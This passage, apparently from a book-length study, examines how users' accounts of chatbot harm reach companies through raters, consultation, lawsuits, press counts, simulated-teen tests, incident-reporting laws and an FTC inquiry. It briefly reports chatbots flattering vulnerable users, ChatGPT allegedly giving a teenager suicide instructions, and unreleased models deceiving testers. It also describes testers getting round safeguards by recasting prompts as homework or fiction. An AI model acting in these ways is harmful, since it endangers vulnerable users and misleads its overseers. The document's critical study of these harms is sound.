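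Contractors' accounts also bear on the quality of the companies' evidence. TechCrunch reported in December 2024 that contractors who rated answers from Google's Gemini could no longer skip questions outside their expertise. They now had to rate the parts they understood and add a note. One contractor objected that skipping had passed such questions to someone better qualified. Google replied that the ratings do not directly affect its algorithms, though they are useful in aggregate.

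The contractor was well placed to make this point because raters know when they are guessing, while a manager who sees that a model's medical answers score 4.2 out of 5 can't tell how many raters knew any medicine. The company can correct for this by reading the notes, but if it only averages the scores, guesses count as much as informed ratings.

### How a group's experience becomes a test, a rating or a rule

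Community testimony comes from people who share an experience, such as an illness or a disability, and it has to change form before it can affect a model. For example, a support group for people recovering from eating disorders might tell a company that its chatbot praises them for "discipline" when they describe skipping meals.

Engineers could turn this into a test by drafting conversations in which a user mentions missed meals with some pride, and deciding which replies fail. The test would be precise, and the company could run it on every new model. But the results would depend on the wording. If the engineers write only obvious cases, a model may pass and still praise a user who only hints at missing meals.

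The company could instead ask members of the group to rate replies. That would capture judgements they might find hard to put into words, and engineers could use the scores in training. However, the scores wouldn't show why members rated a reply as they did, and they would lose most of their influence on training if the company averaged them with thousands of ratings from people who have never had an eating disorder.

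A third possibility is a rule, for example that the model should not compliment a user on eating less. A rule covers cases that nobody has tested, and outsiders can read it if the company publishes it. It can also be too broad, since a doctor may have told another user to eat less. In each of these conversions, an employee decides what the group meant, so it would be wise to show the group the result and ask whether it still describes the problem.

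Anthropic tried to get rules directly from the public in 2023. In its Collective Constitutional AI experiment, which it ran with the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, about 1,000 Americans proposed 1,127 principles for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals. About half of the ideas in the resulting constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own. Anthropic trained a model on the public version and found that it showed less social bias than a comparison model and was about as capable. In 2024 the company added a principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its commercial model Claude 3.

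The experiment favoured statements that drew agreement across different groups of voters. This is a sensible way to write rules for everybody, but it works badly for rare harms. Most voters have never had an eating disorder and may see no need for a rule about missed meals.

Google DeepMind's STELA project took the opposite approach. Bergman and colleagues (2024) held discussions with four historically underrepresented groups in the United States, who talked through examples of a language model's replies and what they would want from it. Discussion brings out reasons that a vote would miss, but it is slow and reaches few people. The researchers presented STELA as a method for finding out what people want, and did not promise that any Google product would follow the results.

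Companies still consult the public, though the largest recent exercise looks more like a survey than a discussion. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that it had asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge replies to contested questions and compared their views with its Model Spec. It changed the Model Spec on some of the points where participants disagreed with it. Participants had some influence, but OpenAI chose the questions and decided which disagreements to act on.

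### The same advice for different users

Two pieces of research suggest what a company can miss when the people who judge its models know too little about the users, or resemble only some of them. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) studied advice about health and money. Advice to clear a debt by cutting back on spending may be safe for someone with savings but dangerous for someone already skipping medication to save money. A tester who sees only the question and the reply can't tell which situation the user is in.

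The researchers used language models to turn about 2,700 Reddit posts into general questions that anyone might ask. They kept six questions for each of eight themes, such as debt management and home ownership. Professionals with experience in health care or financial advice then invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability, and the researchers selected 72 of these profiles. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, for example debt, isolation and chronic illness.

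GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions without any information about the clients. OpenAI's o3 model then scored each answer twice for safety on a scale from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for a particular client whose profile it was given.

| Who the advice was for | Judge's score (out of 7) |
|---|---|
| A generic user | 5, safe |
| A client of low vulnerability | 5 to 6 |
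| A client of medium vulnerability | About 4 for health; about the same as the generic score for money |
| A client of high vulnerability | 3, somewhat unsafe |

The pattern held for all three models and in both subjects. A company that tested for a generic user would therefore have somewhat underrated the advice for people in comfortable circumstances and overrated it for those most vulnerable to harm.

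Real users might tell the chatbot about themselves, so the researchers tested the effect of adding one, three or five facts about the client to the question. They drew up one list of facts from what 100 people per theme said they would be likely to mention, and another from what ten professionals per theme thought most relevant. The two lists were very similar. With the added facts, the scores for highly vulnerable clients rose from 3 to almost 4, but a gap of about one point remained between the scores with and without the full profile.

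The study's main weakness is that no human expert checked o3's scores. A language model that reads about a client's debts and illness may mark an answer down because the profile sounds alarming, even if the advice would not hurt that client. Kempermann and colleagues acknowledge the lack of expert validation and advise caution about the exact numbers. They also tested single questions, so we can infer little from the results about long conversations or about chatbots that remember earlier ones.

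The direction of the result is still believable, because a drug that suits most patients can similarly harm one with bad kidneys. The result also gives a company a reason other than sympathy to listen to relatives and clinicians, who know the circumstances that the test left out. The study has the same limitation on a smaller scale, since professionals, not vulnerable people themselves, described the vulnerable clients.

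### When raters disagree

Ratings of harm also depend on who gives them. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), Ali and colleagues collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who judged a model's replies on five qualities, including toxicity, stereotyping, helpfulness and emotional awareness. Men rated the replies 18% less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did, so minority participants do not always judge a model more harshly.

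Companies often use a majority vote to reduce several ratings to one label, which can erase this kind of difference. Suppose 100 people rate a joke, and 20 of them belong to the group it is about. If 16 of those 20 and 24 of the other 80 find it harmful, the joke is labeled harmless by 60 votes to 40 and goes into the training data. The label doesn't show that four fifths of the raters from that group found the joke harmful.

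Ali and colleagues also compared ways of training models on the ratings, and found that keeping the disagreement in the data reduced toxic output by roughly 53% more than majority voting did. That is a practical reason to preserve disagreement, apart from any argument about fairness, though the figure depends on the models and on how the researchers measured toxicity.

The difference between groups doesn't show which group is right. Some people may notice a harm that others overlook, or may read the same words differently. A company has to judge this itself, and it can only do so if it has kept the separate ratings and knows something about the raters.

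Most published safety tests make little use of such information. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 tests and found that 170 check only for risks their designers had defined in advance. Only five cover problems that other researchers have documented but safety testers rarely measure, such as a model's different effects on vulnerable groups. Thirty-six distinguish between more and less severe harms, and in 14 of those the designers give a principled reason for where they draw the lines. In the other 22, they rely on their own judgement or a language model's labels, or give no reason.

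These are published benchmarks, and the companies' private tests may be better. Yu and colleagues recommend letting outsiders submit cases through an official portal, crediting contributors, and involving affected people in the design. Campaign groups that test chatbots uninvited already write such cases, but companies can ignore them.

### Consultation without power

Critics have long suspected that public consultation serves the people who hold it. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), the American policy analyst Sherry Arnstein ranked ways of involving the public by how much power they transfer. She counted consultation as tokenism when nothing guarantees that officials will act on what they hear. A company can hold a panel, ignore it, and still tell regulators that it listened. On this view, an invitation may be worse than none, because the company benefits from the participants'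 reputations. Gyges similarly argues that embedding METR looks like an attempt to escape real oversight.

The objection is strong when a company keeps both the advice and its response private. It is weaker against the assessors, who can at least publish their disagreements, and against the 2023 experiment, which did add a rule to Claude.

Giving panels real power is also risky. A thousand Americans can't speak for users in Lagos or Jakarta, and people with the time to join a panel may differ from those without it. Participants can also be wrong about technical matters. A panel might vote to let a model explain a laboratory method that sounds harmless but that a virologist would recognize as the missing step in making a weapon. Even on questions of well-being, enthusiastic users might reject a safeguard that protects a few people they have never met.

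This is a good argument against letting a panel decide everything, but it doesn't discredit most of the testimony. People recovering from eating disorders can report that a model's compliments made them eat less without understanding how engineers trained it. They are better witnesses to that than a virologist, whose expertise is needed on questions about viruses. A company could give different groups authority over different questions, though many cases would need both kinds of knowledge.

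OpenAI could also promise to respond to panels without giving them a veto, as it did for the experts who reviewed its work on gpt-oss. Doing the same for a patients' group would take a few days of staff time. The company might still decide against the group, but the group's members and everyone else could see whether OpenAI had doubted their account, thought the remedy too expensive, or had a better reason.

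## Accounts that arrive through courts, the press and regulators

A company that consults a patients' group can ignore what it hears. A newspaper that is about to publish is harder to ignore, and a court is much harder. Since 2025, people who say that an AI system harmed them have taken their accounts to both, and lawyers, campaign groups and state attorneys general now speak for them. In Becker's terms, the situation has become political, because organised groups openly dispute the companies' right to say whether their products are safe.

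When Allan Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support team in 2025, he received advice about personalisation. That November, he was one of seven plaintiffs who sued the company in California, with help from the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project. His main evidence both times was his conversation with ChatGPT, but OpenAI had to respond to the lawsuit because a company that ignores one can lose by default.

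### The press count

By November 2025, *New York Times* reporters had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died (Hill and Valentino-DeVries). Together, these accounts are much harder to dismiss than a single letter to a help desk.

Reporters can read transcripts, interview relatives and doctors, and ask the company for its side before they publish. The company has no legal duty to answer, but the story will appear anyway. Reporters can also ask other experts about the company's statements. Sam Altman had written that ChatGPT could cause serious problems for "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states". Mental health professionals told the *Times* that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. Someone can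 be prone to delusions without a chatbot causing one, so both statements can be true.

The count is weak evidence of how common these crises are. Fifty cases among 800 million weekly users is one in 16 million, but the true rate must be higher, since reporters find only the people who come forward or whose relatives do. We also can't infer that a fifth of such crises end in hospital, because the worst cases are the most likely to reach a reporter. The reporters counted crises that happened during conversations with ChatGPT, so we don't know how many of them ChatGPT caused.

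The count came too late to have prompted the main safety changes of 2025, because OpenAI had already released the less sycophantic GPT-5 in August and its update for users in distress in October. Earlier press stories may have contributed to those changes. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI pieced the problem together from its study with MIT, the failed April update, and users' reports online and by email. Outside accounts therefore seem to have played a part, but nobody can say how much the press contributed.

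### The Raine suit

Adam Raine, a teenager in California, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and died by suicide in April. His parents sued OpenAI for wrongful death in August. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family and eventually gave him instructions. OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer to the court that November, arguing that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to help more than 100 times. Both descriptions of the conversations could be accurate.

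Filing a complaint does not prove its allegations, but it gives the plaintiffs powers that a letter-writer lacks. The defendant has to answer by a deadline. In discovery, the exchange of evidence before a trial, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents and question employees under oath. They may learn what the staff knew and when, which Brooks could not have found out from the help desk.

After the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, without admitting that it had caused Adam's death. The acknowledgement gave test designers a reason to use long conversations, as OpenAI did in its 2026 system cards.

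OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the suit. Jackson (2025), in *ChatGPT's New Parental Controls Include Notifications About Self-Harm*, describes a system that automatically flags possible danger and passes the exchange to specially trained staff, who may alert a parent. By default, parents cannot read their child's conversations. OpenAI says in *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) that it will share only what a parent or the emergency services need to protect the teenager.

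The suit probably influenced these changes, since they came soon afterwards and dealt with the same kind of danger. But OpenAI's head of safety systems was already presenting work on vulnerable users in June, and a campaign group published a critical test of ChatGPT with simulated teenagers in early August. The controls followed all three, so we can't tell from the timing which of them mattered.

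In July 2026, OpenAI began to alert parents when it bans a linked teenager's account for violent activity, according to its *Einführung von Kindersicherungen*. This came five months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. OpenAI had suspended the suspect's account before the shooting but had not contacted the police. Here too, a connection is plausible, but only the order of events is documented.

### From private suits to state suits

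Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count 13 complaints against OpenAI on 13 and 14 October 2026. Eight came from state attorneys general and four from private individuals, and one was a proposed class action about children's data. Florida had already sued in June, and Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) mentions a suit by British Columbia in September and dozens of private suits.

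Tech Justice Law (2026), the organisation behind the four private suits, announced that one of them concerns the death of a 15-year-old. It and its partners had already filed a dozen suits, many of which the California courts have joined in a single coordinated proceeding. The organisation acts as the spokesman in what Becker calls a political situation, and its cases are harder to dismiss as isolated because the courts handle them together.

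The states mostly allege deception. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they accuse OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to be too agreeable and to imitate compassion, and of misleading consumers about its safety. Such a claim is in one way easier to prove than a family's, because a state can concentrate on what OpenAI told the public and what it knew, while the Raines have to connect the chatbot to one death. Warnings from inside the company are therefore valuable evidence, and Bernard and Hendrix report that the states rely on whistleblowers to argue that OpenAI should have been aware of the dangers.

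The attorneys general also ignore the distinction in safety frameworks between catastrophic and other risks. Their complaints cover delusions and bad medical advice alongside the Hugging Face incident, and Iowa brings a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Some states want a court to restrict self-improving models unless the company can show the models are aligned with human values.

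Oregon sued OpenAI on 17 November. OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026) reports that the state is seeking at least $2.035 billion and alleges that OpenAI wilfully misrepresented ChatGPT as safe for children. The attorney general, Dan Rayfield, goes further in a press release by Duncan (2026), *AG Rayfield Launches "Keeping Kids Safe" Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI*, saying that the company "knows that ChatGPT is harming children", which Oregon still has to prove.

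Rayfield told OPB that no specific incident in Oregon had led to the suit. It arose from incidents elsewhere in the country, and the press release also cites "multiple studies" of what ChatGPT tells children. A state can therefore act before anyone within its borders dies. But the suit doesn't measure how many Oregonians have complained, and attorneys general have their own reasons to sue. They are mostly elected politicians, and Meta had just agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims about children's safety (Levy 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

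OpenAI did not immediately comment on the Oregon suit. In October it had replied to the other states that no system can be perfect. It pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for minors, and asked for industry-wide rules.

Litigation works less well against a company that runs out of money. Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots and has faced claims over several teenagers' suicides, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. According to *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), an analysis by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Disney is opening the bidding at $20 million for a licence to Character.AI's technology. Families with claims against a bankrupt company usually have to compete with its other creditors, and the chatbots may continue under another name.

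### Tests with simulated teenagers

Campaign groups have tested ChatGPT by posing as its users. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media for families, had just finished a round of tests on teenage accounts when OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. Its researchers ran the same prompts again after the launch, more than 4,000 in all, to see what the new settings had changed.

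*ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, by Common Sense Media's testing arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, rates the product an "unacceptable risk". It reports that ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals it should have made. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no parent received an alert. Some protections worked, including the refusal of explicit sexual role-play. The institute gets part of its funding from industry, including makers of products it evaluates, but says it has full editorial independence.

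OpenAI disputed the results in some detail, as Fried (2026) reports in *Not safe for kids*:

- **Alerts:** OpenAI said that much of the testing took place before the parents' and teenagers' accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours.
- **Referrals:** It said that its own, larger data showed an increase in crisis resources shown to users under 18.
- **Age:** Testers with adult accounts had said they were 13 without ever getting the teenage version. OpenAI replied that it deliberately relies on several signals and can take up to two weeks.

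The reply about alerts could be right. The institute received alerts on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, and concluded that alerts depend on an account's history. But those older accounts had presumably also finished linking, so the result fits both explanations. Someone could find out which is right by linking a new account, leaving it unused for a week and then sending a first message about suicide.

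The reply about referrals is weaker, because ChatGPT can make more referrals and still miss many conversations that need one. If it used to show a crisis line in 100 conversations and now shows it in 150, but 210 needed it, it still misses more than a quarter of them.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which also publishes as the Center for Countering Digital Harm, published a harsher test in November. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026) reports that researchers set up four accounts for 13-year-olds, in Britain, Ireland, the United States and Canada, and sent 120 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. They judged 41% of the replies harmful. They then reworked the prompts that had received safe replies, for example by presenting them as homework or fiction, and the harmful share rose to 82%.

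Forty-one per cent of the 120 prompts is about 49 and 82% is about 98, so the disguises worked on roughly 49 of the remaining 71. This shows how easily a determined teenager can get round the safeguards, but the 82% figure doesn't mean that an ordinary teenager receives a harmful reply four times out of five.

The first figure depends on the researchers' definition of harmful, which included any information that could enable the behaviour, even when ChatGPT added a warning or a crisis line. Common Sense Media, testing in the same season, found that ChatGPT generally did not give instructions for suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The groups used different prompts and standards, so their results don't necessarily conflict, but neither is a neutral measurement of how dangerous ChatGPT is.

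They agree more closely on alerts. The four parent accounts in the November test received three notifications in total, all about suicide and self-harm. None were about eating disorders, although OpenAI had announced in August that it was adding alerts about them.

### Why a staged test convinces people

Unlike a family, a tester knows exactly what the account's owner typed, keeps every reply, counts the safe ones too, and can publish the prompts so that others can repeat the test. A company can't respond to the test by saying that the user was already ill, or that it would need to see private conversations. A mother usually finds the transcript after the harm is done, and people may suspect that grief has distorted her judgement.

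The format probably helps too. A set of prompts with a percentage as the result looks like one of the company's own evaluations, so engineers can check it and reporters can put the percentage in a headline. The testers also work for a known organisation with researchers and a press office. The effect of that standing is hard to separate from the effect of the better method, because a campaign group normally has both.

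But no children took part in these tests, and nobody was hurt. The tests can show what ChatGPT will write, but not how many teenagers ask such questions, how the replies affect them, or what happens when a real person has confided in a chatbot for three months. The families' accounts are better evidence on the last two points.

Families and testers therefore strengthen each other's case, and Oregon has used both kinds of evidence. The center says its 2025 study, *Fake Friend*, is helping the state, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). Researchers in that study judged 638 of 1,200 replies (53%) harmful, according to Commbox's summary, *Fake friend*. The drop to 41% in the newer report is not evidence of progress, because the earlier figure came from sending prompts repeatedly through OpenAI's developer interface.

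OpenAI responded to *Fake Friend* by saying that it was working on recognising distress, but MarketBeat notes that the company did not directly address the findings. The Center for Countering Digital Hate then tested the complaint channel by reporting harmful replies to OpenAI. It heard back about only one, according to *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. Twenty reports is a small sample, and OpenAI may have read reports it did not answer, but the result suggests that Brooks's trouble in getting a useful reply was not unusual.

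The clearest outside evidence of improvement also comes from Common Sense Media. In October 2025 it worked with Stanford psychiatrists to compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o, and they found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford laboratory, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 still could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI later added summaries to track risks over time. These address the kind of problem Vasan described, though there is no sign that her criticism prompted them.

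### What counts as a reportable incident

Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that no US federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harm to children. Laws in California, New York and the European Union do require the developers of the most capable models to report certain incidents. If an account of harm falls outside a law's definition of an incident, that law doesn't require the developer to report it.

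| Law | Who reports, and how soon | Protection for staff | Psychological harm to one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent; members of the public may also report | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Does not qualify |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Developers within 72 hours | None of its own; general employment law applies | Does not qualify |
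| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Developers within 10 days of learning of a death, or 15 days for serious harm to health | EU whistleblower rules, which also cover contractors and former staff | Can qualify if the harm is serious |

California's law, in force since January 2026, covers "critical safety incidents". These include harm from a catastrophic risk, which is a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The risk must also take one of a few forms, such as a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The law also covers death or bodily injury that follows the theft of a model or a loss of control over it, and a model's deception of its own developer if that materially raises catastrophic risk.

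Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services must run a reporting channel that anyone can use, and the form must include a question about why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. A mother whose son became psychotic could fill in the form, but she would have no good answer to that question. Even a suicide would probably not qualify, unless a lawyer could persuade the office that the chatbot was out of control even though it was talking as its developer had trained it to. New York's lawmakers amended the RAISE Act to follow California's definitions closely, so she would have the same problem there.

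The protection for staff in SB 53 is similarly narrow. The law protects a researcher who assesses catastrophic risk and reports a substantial danger of that kind, and it requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. It doesn't cover a support agent who has read 200 letters about delusions, because the agent's job isn't to assess catastrophic risk and the letters don't describe one. California's general whistleblower law would still protect the agent for reporting a suspected breach of the law, but some serious harms don't break any law.

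The European definition is much wider. A serious incident includes one person's death or serious harm to one person's health, and the code of practice specifies that the harm can be mental or physical. The company has to report an incident only if it knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved, directly or indirectly. A psychosis that puts one user in hospital could therefore be reportable in the EU but not in California.

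Companies that sign the code also agree to help users report incidents, and the code suggests that they look for incidents in press reports and on social media. A newspaper story could therefore start the time limit for meeting a legal duty. But the staff who decide whether the model was involved could make that decision as carelessly as OpenAI's support team read Brooks's letters.

Legislation is also the route with the best evidence that it caused a change. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework expressly to show how it meets the California and EU laws. The EU's code requires its signatories to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, which very probably explains why OpenAI put manipulation back on its list of risks in that document. So far, though, the only documented change is to a framework.

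### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, opened an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026. It sent both companies civil subpoenas on 14 October, as an agency spokesperson confirmed in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each subpoena is more than 50 pages long. According to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026), the FTC used them to request documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy, along with marketing materials. Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

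The legal basis for the FTC's inquiry is harm to consumers, but consumers' complaints do not seem to have prompted it. Curi describes it as one of the government's responses to incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests. The week before, a federal task force whose co-chair also heads the FTC had ordered the whole industry to report incidents immediately. The FTC had focused more directly on users in September 2025, when it ordered OpenAI and six other companies to explain how they assess the effects of companion chatbots on children.

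A subpoena can still help people like Brooks. The FTC can compare a company's advertising with its internal records, and unanswered letters about psychological harm would be relevant to that comparison. But an investigation does not establish wrongdoing, and it is hard to credit this one with any safeguard yet. OpenAI named its four embedded assessors a month after the subpoenas, but Altman had already promised such access in September.

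The inquiry also covers METR, as Capelouto and Gold (2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*. If the FTC demands the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report, the agency may see material that the company declined to show a parliamentary committee.

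## How much weight a report of harm deserves

Becker's hierarchy covers both the right to be heard and credibility, and the two need different remedies. A company that doesn't read its users' letters can hire more readers, and a court can make it hand over a mother's letter. Whoever reads the letter still has to decide how far to believe her, which is harder because some letters will be wrong. Many readers of Becker's essay think he told researchers to back the underdog, so it may look like a poor guide to this problem.

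### Whether Becker told researchers to take sides

Warren and Garthwaite read the essay roughly that way. In their account, academics either work for progressive change or defend the established order by doing nothing, and Becker thought they could not hide behind scientific objectivity. There is some support for this in the text, where Becker wrote that "the question is not whether we should take sides", since everyone will, and that sociologists cannot work from a position free of bias. The American sociologist Alvin Gouldner called this "underdog sociology" in 1968. On this reading, a user's account of harm would deserve belief because a user gave it.

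Hammersley thinks the reading is mistaken, and that it comes from Becker's habit of using "bias" for several different things. He finds four of them in the essay:

- Somebody accuses the researcher of bias.
- The researcher likes some of the people in the study more than others, and finds their views more plausible.
- The study leaves out some points of view, because no study can include them all.
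- Sympathy or outside pressure leads the researcher into systematic error.

Researchers can avoid the fourth but not the first three, and Becker thought they had a duty to avoid it. A sociologist who likes a hospital's patients may still report accurately that the doctors treat them well. Careful work may attract more accusations than careless work if it contradicts the officials.

Becker asked researchers to use their methods so impartially that "a belief to which we are especially sympathetic could be proved untrue". He called it sentimental to avoid a question because we would rather not know the answer. Someone who sympathises with the families suing OpenAI and a product manager who is proud of an update should therefore both want a study that could prove them wrong, such as a count of delusional conversations before and after the update.

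Becker doubted that a study could cover every side. A researcher who has listened to a prison's inmates can then interview the administrator, but the administrator's superiors will complain that nobody asked them. A fully balanced picture would require studying all of society at once. At an AI company, a support agent might blame the manager who sets the time limit for each ticket, and the manager might blame the budget.

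Hammersley's reading is better, because Becker's demand for impartial methods makes no sense if there are only rival points of view. Becker's earlier work on deviance also allowed that people can be falsely accused. Hammersley admits that some ambiguity remains, since in 1986 Becker described knowledge as what he could get other people to accept. Hammersley also thinks Becker expected sound research to unsettle the powerful and welcomed this, but as a by-product rather than a goal.

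### Testimonial injustice and justified doubt

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the British philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it testimonial injustice when a hearer, because of prejudice, gives a speaker less credibility than the evidence warrants. Her best-known example comes from the novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, in which a white jury in Alabama disbelieves Tom Robinson, a Black man, despite strong evidence that he is innocent. An honest mistake about a speaker is not testimonial injustice, so establishing it requires showing both that the hearer believed too little and that prejudice was the reason.

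Fricker's idea overlaps with Becker's, but the prejudices that concern her most attach to a person's social identity, such as race or sex, and follow that person from one setting to another. Becker's ranks belong to positions. A judge who complains to an AI company has a low rank there as a user but probably faces little prejudice, while a user with a diagnosis of schizophrenia may face prejudice as well as low rank. Fricker also points out that prejudice can stop people from asking someone for information at all, and that this can be an injustice too.

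Staff can reasonably doubt a deluded user's claim that a chatbot has become conscious. But the same user may still be reliable about not having slept for four days, and the transcript shows what the chatbot wrote, regardless of the user's credibility. Doubt about the consciousness claim is therefore no reason to ignore the transcript.

A company could test whether its staff take a complaint less seriously when it comes from someone of lower status. It might give 200 of them the same complaint and transcript, tell half that a lawyer sent it and half that a cleaner did, and compare their responses. A psychiatrist would be a worse choice than a lawyer if the complaint was about delusions, because a psychiatrist's opinion on those is better evidence. The company could also investigate 100 complaints that staff had dismissed. If staff had expected five to be sound and 30 were, they had been too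 sceptical, though the company would still need to find out why.

Medicine offers some evidence of how this looks to people low in the hierarchy. Britain lets patients report suspected side effects directly to the medicines regulator through its Yellow Card Scheme. *The importance of direct patient reporting of suspected adverse drug reactions* (Anderson, Krska and colleagues, 2011) analysed comments from 1,238 people who had done so. Of these, 106 mentioned health professionals who were dismissive or failed to report reactions. One woman wrote that her doctor denied any link between the medicine and her difficulties, and she valued a scheme that "bypasses professionals' prejudices".

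Her doctor may have been right about the medicine. The researchers did not ask the doctors, and patients who feel ignored have more reason than others to report directly. But the scheme accepts reports based on suspicion alone, so a doctor could have sent in the patient's report without believing it. An AI company's support agents could likewise pass on a letter about psychological harm without believing it.

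### What three reports are worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, can be used to calculate how much a report should count. To take an example with invented numbers, suppose a company releases an update, and its staff think there is a 1% chance that it makes some users' delusions worse. Suppose also that the likelihood ratio is five, meaning that a report of this harm is five times more likely to arrive if the update causes the harm than if it doesn't.

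A probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, and each independent report multiplies the odds by five. After three reports, the odds are 125 to 99, a probability of 125/224, or about 56%.

| Independent reports | Odds that the update causes the harm | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 5 to 99 | 5% |
| 2 | 25 to 99 | 20% |
| 3 | 125 to 99 | 56% |
| 4 | 625 to 99 | 86% |

The reports are independent if, whatever the truth about the update, receiving one doesn't make another more likely. Reports from three people who all wrote after reading the same news story are not independent. If the company counts their letters as one report, the probability rises only to about 5%. That is the most cautious treatment, and it may be too harsh, because the story may only have told people with real experiences where to report them. If the second and third letters instead each multiplied the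 odds by 1.5, the probability would be about 10%.

The same arithmetic shows how much a company's estimate falls when it fails to hear reports or to believe them. If three independent reports arrive and the help desk passes on only one, the decision-makers will put the probability of harm at 5%. If they see all three but give each a likelihood ratio of 1.5 because the writers are only users, they will put it at about 3%. Fricker would call this an injustice if the right ratio is 5 and prejudice explains the lower one, but if 1.5 is right, the staff have judged the reports correctly.

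A company can estimate the ratio from the number of reports it receives. Some of its hundreds of millions of users will write about delusions whatever it releases. If 40 such letters come in an ordinary month, then 43 in the month after an update mean very little, but 200 would be strong evidence of a problem unless a news story had prompted them. A full transcript, like the one Allan Brooks offered to OpenAI, should also count for more than a bare complaint, whoever sends it.

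People may also start from different probabilities. Three independent reports raise a starting probability of 0.1% to about 11%, and one of 10% to about 93%, so two honest readers can disagree about the same reports. They may still agree on what to do next. A 5% chance of serious harm easily justifies spending a day reading the transcripts, though it may not justify withdrawing a product that millions of people find useful.

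### OpenAI's prevalence estimates

OpenAI tried to measure how common such problems are from the conversations themselves rather than from complaints. Its staff wrote detailed guides to the signs of distress, and outside clinicians reviewed them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the safety systems team then analysed a statistical sample of conversations after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI published the results that October, and The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converted them into numbers of people, using a total of 800 million weekly users. Raicu notes in *About Chatbot Psychosis* that this total came from Sam Altman.

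| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some users belong in more than one row, so the rows don't add up to a total.

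Signs this rare are hard to count. Imagine a detector that catches 90% of the users who show signs of psychosis or mania (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99.9% of those who don't (its specificity). These two figures are invented, and they would be excellent for a system that has to judge a person's state of mind from text. At a true rate of 0.07%, the results for a million users would be:

| | Shows signs | Doesn't show signs | Total |
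|---|---|---|---|
| Detector flags the user | 630 | 999 | 1,629 |
| Detector clears the user | 70 | 998,301 | 998,371 |
| Total | 700 | 999,300 | 1,000,000 |

Only 630 of the 1,629 flags are correct, or about 39%. If the company alerted someone about each flagged user, it would be wrong about three times out of five. OpenAI makes the same point in a footnote, comparing its task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

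A company can still use a detector like this to estimate the total accurately by subtracting the false alarms it expects, but it has to know the error rate very precisely. If the detector correctly cleared 99.95% of the other users instead of 99.9%, the same 1,629 flags would imply about 1,255 true cases per million, or about a million people worldwide instead of 560,000. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement can change its figures significantly, but it gave no error rates for the detector in its announcement.

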